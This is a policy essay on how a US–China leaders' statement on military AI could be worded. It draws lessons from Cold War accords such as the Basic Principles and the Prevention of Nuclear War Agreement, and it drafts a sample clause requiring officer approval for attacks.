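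Kissinger and his co-author, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, recommended learning from the Cold War. They listed the agreements they thought most useful, including the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the missile defence treaty of 1972 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did not mention the Basic Principles or the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, although Kissinger had negotiated both. The presidential meeting they proposed was more like those two accords than the treaties, because at first it would not have limited or verified anything. They chose this approach for speed, because arms control had taken decades to develop and they thought governments had to agree on restraints before building AI into their defences.

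### What a statement can achieve

Presidents can give officials permission to start work. This matters particularly in China, where officials tend to wait for their leaders on sensitive subjects. In July 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that diplomacy between heads of state had an irreplaceable guiding role, and that China was willing to implement the leaders' consensus on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) is more cautious, suggesting that a summit could either produce symbolic announcements or prompt further talks.

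CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that analysts valued the working groups from the September 2026 summit, which might stop disputes from escalating, although the leaders had made no major breakthrough. But the AI incident channel was still under development in mid-November. A leaders' statement authorizing such work is useful only if someone is then assigned to do it.

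A joint statement also gives each government words to quote in protest. Carter quoted the Basic Principles over Afghanistan and achieved nothing, but that was a hard case because Soviet leaders feared losing a communist government on their own border. If American diplomats learned that China was considering automating part of its nuclear launch procedure, they could quote the Lima statement to Chinese officials who were still undecided, and some of those officials might agree.

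Such statements demand more of governments than supporters claim. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser during the negotiations, recalls that the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that the Chinese distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to break with Moscow to agree. This difficulty probably made the sentence more informative, because a promise that requires no sacrifice reveals little about a government's intentions, and Beijing made a small sacrifice for this one.

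ChinaFile's 2025 essay *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* argues that both superpowers showed greater restraint "in recognition of the commitment that they had jointly made". It concedes that they kept fighting proxy wars and seeking advantage, and it gives no case in which a leader held back because of the Basic Principles. Fear of nuclear war explains the caution of October 1973 at least as well as the Basic Principles do. The essay is more convincing on leadership. Nixon and Brezhnev pursued détente against strong opposition inside their own governments, and a signed text shows reluctant officials where their leader stands.

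Such statements may also have a delayed benefit. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that earlier contacts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety technology, and that the lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, want the two countries to start now by discussing how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, without revealing the specific methods that make a model misbehave. Scientists could do some of this without a presidential statement, but government laboratories would probably want one.

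### What can go wrong

Critics fear that a statement will reassure people who ought to stay worried. A member of Congress who hears that humans will always control military AI, for example, may ask fewer questions about it. The 1973 war gives this argument only limited support, since American surprise came mainly from misjudging the Arab states, not from trusting Moscow. False reassurance could be more dangerous with AI, because satellite photographs can show missiles moving towards a front but not a change in software.

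Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a partial reply in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He says that talks need not depend on trust, because an expert can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. If the two governments know nothing about each other's safeguards, each will assume that the other has none. This is a good argument for talks between experts, but it gives less support to a sentence that two presidents announce and nobody discusses further.

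A vague statement can also start quarrels about bad faith. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* predicts that Chinese officials and media will call any unwelcome American act a violation of the May 2026 formula. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a similar formula, a "constructive strategic partnership", and China soon sent a delegation to the United States to find out what it might mean. The article's author interpreted for the delegates, who went home without an answer, and the slogan fell out of use.

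The Nation (2026) is more forgiving, suggesting that after the previous year's economic conflict, it was perhaps enough that Trump and Xi agreed on the phrase at all, even with little idea of what it meant in practice. That is a fair defence of a slogan meant to reduce tensions for a few months, but it does not help an official who has to decide whether a particular weapon complies.

The third danger is alarming allies, as the United States did in 1973 by hiding its talks with Moscow from most of NATO. Japan might reasonably ask whether the Shenzhen understanding affects automated weapons that would help defend it. American allies have less to fear from the content this time, since many have already endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration had 55 endorsements by early 2025, according to Camp and Bachman, but China declined to join. A bilateral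 text that repeated parts of the declaration would look less like a private bargain.

Leaders may also claim credit for work that nobody has done. Bessent called the Shenzhen understanding a major achievement before either government had explained it. A president who has already announced a success has little reason to spend time on the procedure. His defenders can reply that the announcement also gives journalists something to ask about, but journalists can ask useful questions only if the statement includes a task and a date.

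Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, raise a more fundamental objection. They expect China to cheat on any agreement while American courts and institutions make the United States comply, so that the agreement slows only the United States. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, acknowledges China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. But it argues that diplomats can use talks to deliver firm warnings and could explain existing US policy on military AI without accepting new limits.

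The complaint about unequal compliance applies much more strongly to a binding treaty that limits research than to a declaratory accord, because no American court would enforce a sentence in a readout. But a statement so weak that cheating doesn't matter won't restrain much either.

### Do nuclear precedents apply?

Dodge and Hochberg's article also calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and limit. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would find nothing different in the building. (The authors disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.)

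Supporters of an agreement accept much of this. Kissinger and Allison warn that private companies lead AI development, that its products are hard to observe, and that it advances too quickly for long negotiations. Sullivan adds that the threat may come from terrorists or from a system pursuing aims its makers never intended, and that experts disagree about how capable AI will become. He notes that governments basically knew what they were dealing with when it came to nuclear weapons.

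ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a 2024 newsletter article, objects on historical grounds that serious arms talks began only when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. A new military capability then took about a decade to reach the battlefield, whereas AI capabilities were appearing every few months. The article considers it absurd to expect the US or China to hold back its AI development before progress has levelled off, but it ends by mildly defending talks about transparency.

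McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, thinks the debate has focused too much on arms races and treaties. He recommends graduated reciprocation, an older idea in which one government takes a small voluntary step, invites its rival to match it, and persists for a while if the rival hesitates. He also suggests that governments could track the chips that train AI models somewhat as they track uranium. They might detect a large training project this way, but they would not learn who approves an attack.

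Most of these differences are good reasons not to model an AI agreement on a treaty that limits missile numbers. They matter less for the Basic Principles and the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, which set no such limits. Those accords dealt with how the two governments would behave towards each other, and officials can misread a rival's intentions whatever the technology. The lessons about wording therefore carry over fairly well. The main difference that still matters is that an AI accident may begin inside a company, whereas the Soviet and American governments owned their nuclear weapons.

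American negotiators should also be careful about using the US–Soviet analogy in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist describes telling a Chinese counterpart how long it had taken Washington and Moscow to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." ChinaFile's essay on détente says the policy helped reformers who eventually brought the Soviet system down, and admits that this could become Beijing's main reason to resist something similar.

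### Principles first or measures first?

Chinese officials often prefer to settle political principles before technical measures. Richard Solomon, who worked on China on Kissinger's White House staff, described this habit in *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* (1999). He noted that Chinese negotiators later use the principles to criticise the other side for falling short. The foreign ministry describes the same order when it says that leaders guide the relationship and officials implement their consensus. In Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese law professor urges the two countries to seek common ground "while shelving differences" and to jointly shape a framework for governing AI.

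The best argument for this order is that any quarrel over chips or Taiwan can end technical talks if the leaders have not decided that AI safety is worth discussing for its own sake. The 2024 Geneva talks, which drifted into politics and trade, are some evidence for this.

Many American specialists would put technical exchanges before agreements, because the exchanges are worth having even if the next summit goes badly. Sheehan would begin with exchanges on testing and treat a binding agreement as a bonus. He argues that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He would also refuse to trade chips for promises on safety, since he doubts that a government will do difficult safety work well as a concession to another country.

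The division is not strictly national. An article from Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes specific measures against cyber incidents involving AI. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, the Americans MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the leaders to establish a common understanding before negotiating specific outcomes.

The experience of 1972 favours the American order, with practical measures before principles, though not overwhelmingly. The two navies began talking about incidents at sea in October 1971, six months before Brezhnev delivered his draft principles, and their agreement lasted much longer than détente. But the summit gave them an occasion to sign. As a reasonable compromise, the leaders could announce a principle only when officials have a first measure ready to go with it. China would get its political statement, and the United States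 would get a measure that kept working if the two governments later disagreed about what the principle meant.

### How to word a statement

The two governments should first agree on one text in English and Chinese. Washington and Moscow had a single text in 1973, but Kissinger added interpretations at press conferences. The new statement should therefore say that neither government will rely on explanations outside it. Negotiating the text would probably take time, since the Lima sentence took a year. The two governments would also have to agree on what to call the technology. The White House said in September, as CBS News reported, that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese government has kept using "artificial intelligence".

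Any statement that leaders issue on AI should define the terms used to judge compliance. Nixon and Brezhnev did not define "restraint" or "unilateral advantage". *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of early Cold War nuclear diplomacy for the research organisation CNA, recommends defining key terms and not negotiating in public. Negotiating definitions can also reveal each side's plans. If Chinese officials insist on excluding underwater drones from a definition, the Americans will wonder what China is building.

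Where the leaders cannot agree on a definition, they should print both views, as the United States and China did in Shanghai in 1972. The Basic Principles did not do this. The leaders would lose some of the appearance of harmony, which Trump seems to value, but they would reveal little that isn't already public. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

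The promises should name specific acts. Each superpower could decide for itself that it had "exercised restraint", but a captain knew whether he was aiming a gun at another ship, which the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement prohibited. McDonnell describes another example, the suspension of nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1958 without a treaty. It lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Uncertainty about detecting tests complicated the parallel negotiations, but everyone agreed on what a test was. The disadvantage of naming acts is that each side will try to keep its favourite weapon off the list, and may later treat anything unlisted as permitted.

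A duty to consult needs a trigger and a time limit. The 1973 agreement had a vague trigger and no time limit. In a new text, the time limit could run from when either defence ministry learns of a specified event. Officers will resist a deadline because early reports are often wrong and a late notice would breach the agreement. The text could therefore allow a two-line first notice, with the facts to follow.

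Each government should name the office that sends and receives these notices. In 1973 Moscow depended on Kissinger, who was also running the policy it was complaining about. In Washington, the departments that deal with AI would fight over which of them got the role. China would have to let fairly junior officers answer a foreign government, so it might agree only to an automatic acknowledgement.

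The statement should also include a review date. The Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement had none, and the two governments never met to work out what they had learned from the October war about their promises. For AI, a yearly review seems more sensible than the five-yearly one in the missile defence treaty. But reviews give a dissatisfied government a regular chance to reopen the bargain, and one held during a quarrel may fail publicly. Leaving the review to officials would reduce this risk.

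Finally, Washington should show the text to its allies before the leaders announce it. Some will object, and one may leak it. Beijing may also complain that this gives Japan a veto, even if it wants to warn Russia in advance too. These are real drawbacks, but in 1973 secrecy only postponed the allies' anger.

Seeking all eight choices might make agreement impossible. If the negotiators can get only a few, they should probably prioritize named acts, a responsible office and a review date, because officials who know what to discuss, with whom and when can improve the rest later.

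### The Shenzhen sentence rewritten

The narrowest version of the understanding that Bessent reported, as quoted by AsiaOne, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A more testable version might read:

> 1. Neither country's armed forces will attack the other's armed forces or nuclear command systems, by physical or electronic means, unless an officer has first approved that attack.
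> 2. The officer must know the target, have seen the evidence for choosing it, and have the power to refuse. The armed forces will keep a record of each approval for five years.
> 3. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles or drones are exempt.
> 4. If either country's automated system makes such an attack without approval, that country's government will notify the other within two hours of learning of it. Duty officers at the two defence ministries will send and acknowledge these notices.
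> 5. The two ministries will review these rules every twelve months, starting in December 2027.

The first clause lists targets instead of saying "major," and requires approval instead of saying "involved." It avoids the word "territory" because using it would require the two governments to agree on whose territory Taiwan is. As a result, it does not cover an attack on Taiwan's own forces or on a civilian port, and it is narrower than what Bessent described. The third clause includes an exemption because a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile. The exemption does not cover crewed aircraft, since shooting one down by mistake could easily start a crisis.

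Both presidents would find this statement awkward to sign at a friendly summit because it describes how their forces might attack each other. China may also be reluctant to accept limits on its weapons, which Camp and Bachman suggest as a possible reason it did not join the American declaration on military AI.

Compliance with some of the text would be easy to check. Each government would know whether the other had named its duty officers, acknowledged a test message and attended the yearly review. After an attack that both admitted was a mistake, they could compare the time of the notice with the time of the damage. They could also show each other the written orders that put the rule into effect.

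Outsiders would still find it almost impossible to check the approval, because the record would look much the same whether the officer studied the evidence or just pressed a button. His own country's inspectors might notice that he was approving attacks too quickly, and complain. Foreign inspectors would need to see the command system at work, and McDonnell warns against verification so intrusive that it becomes a way of gathering intelligence. A government could also invent the records afterwards, or remove the approval step from its software on the first day of a war.

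Nor would the fourth clause stop a government from reporting a deliberate attack as the act of a faulty machine.
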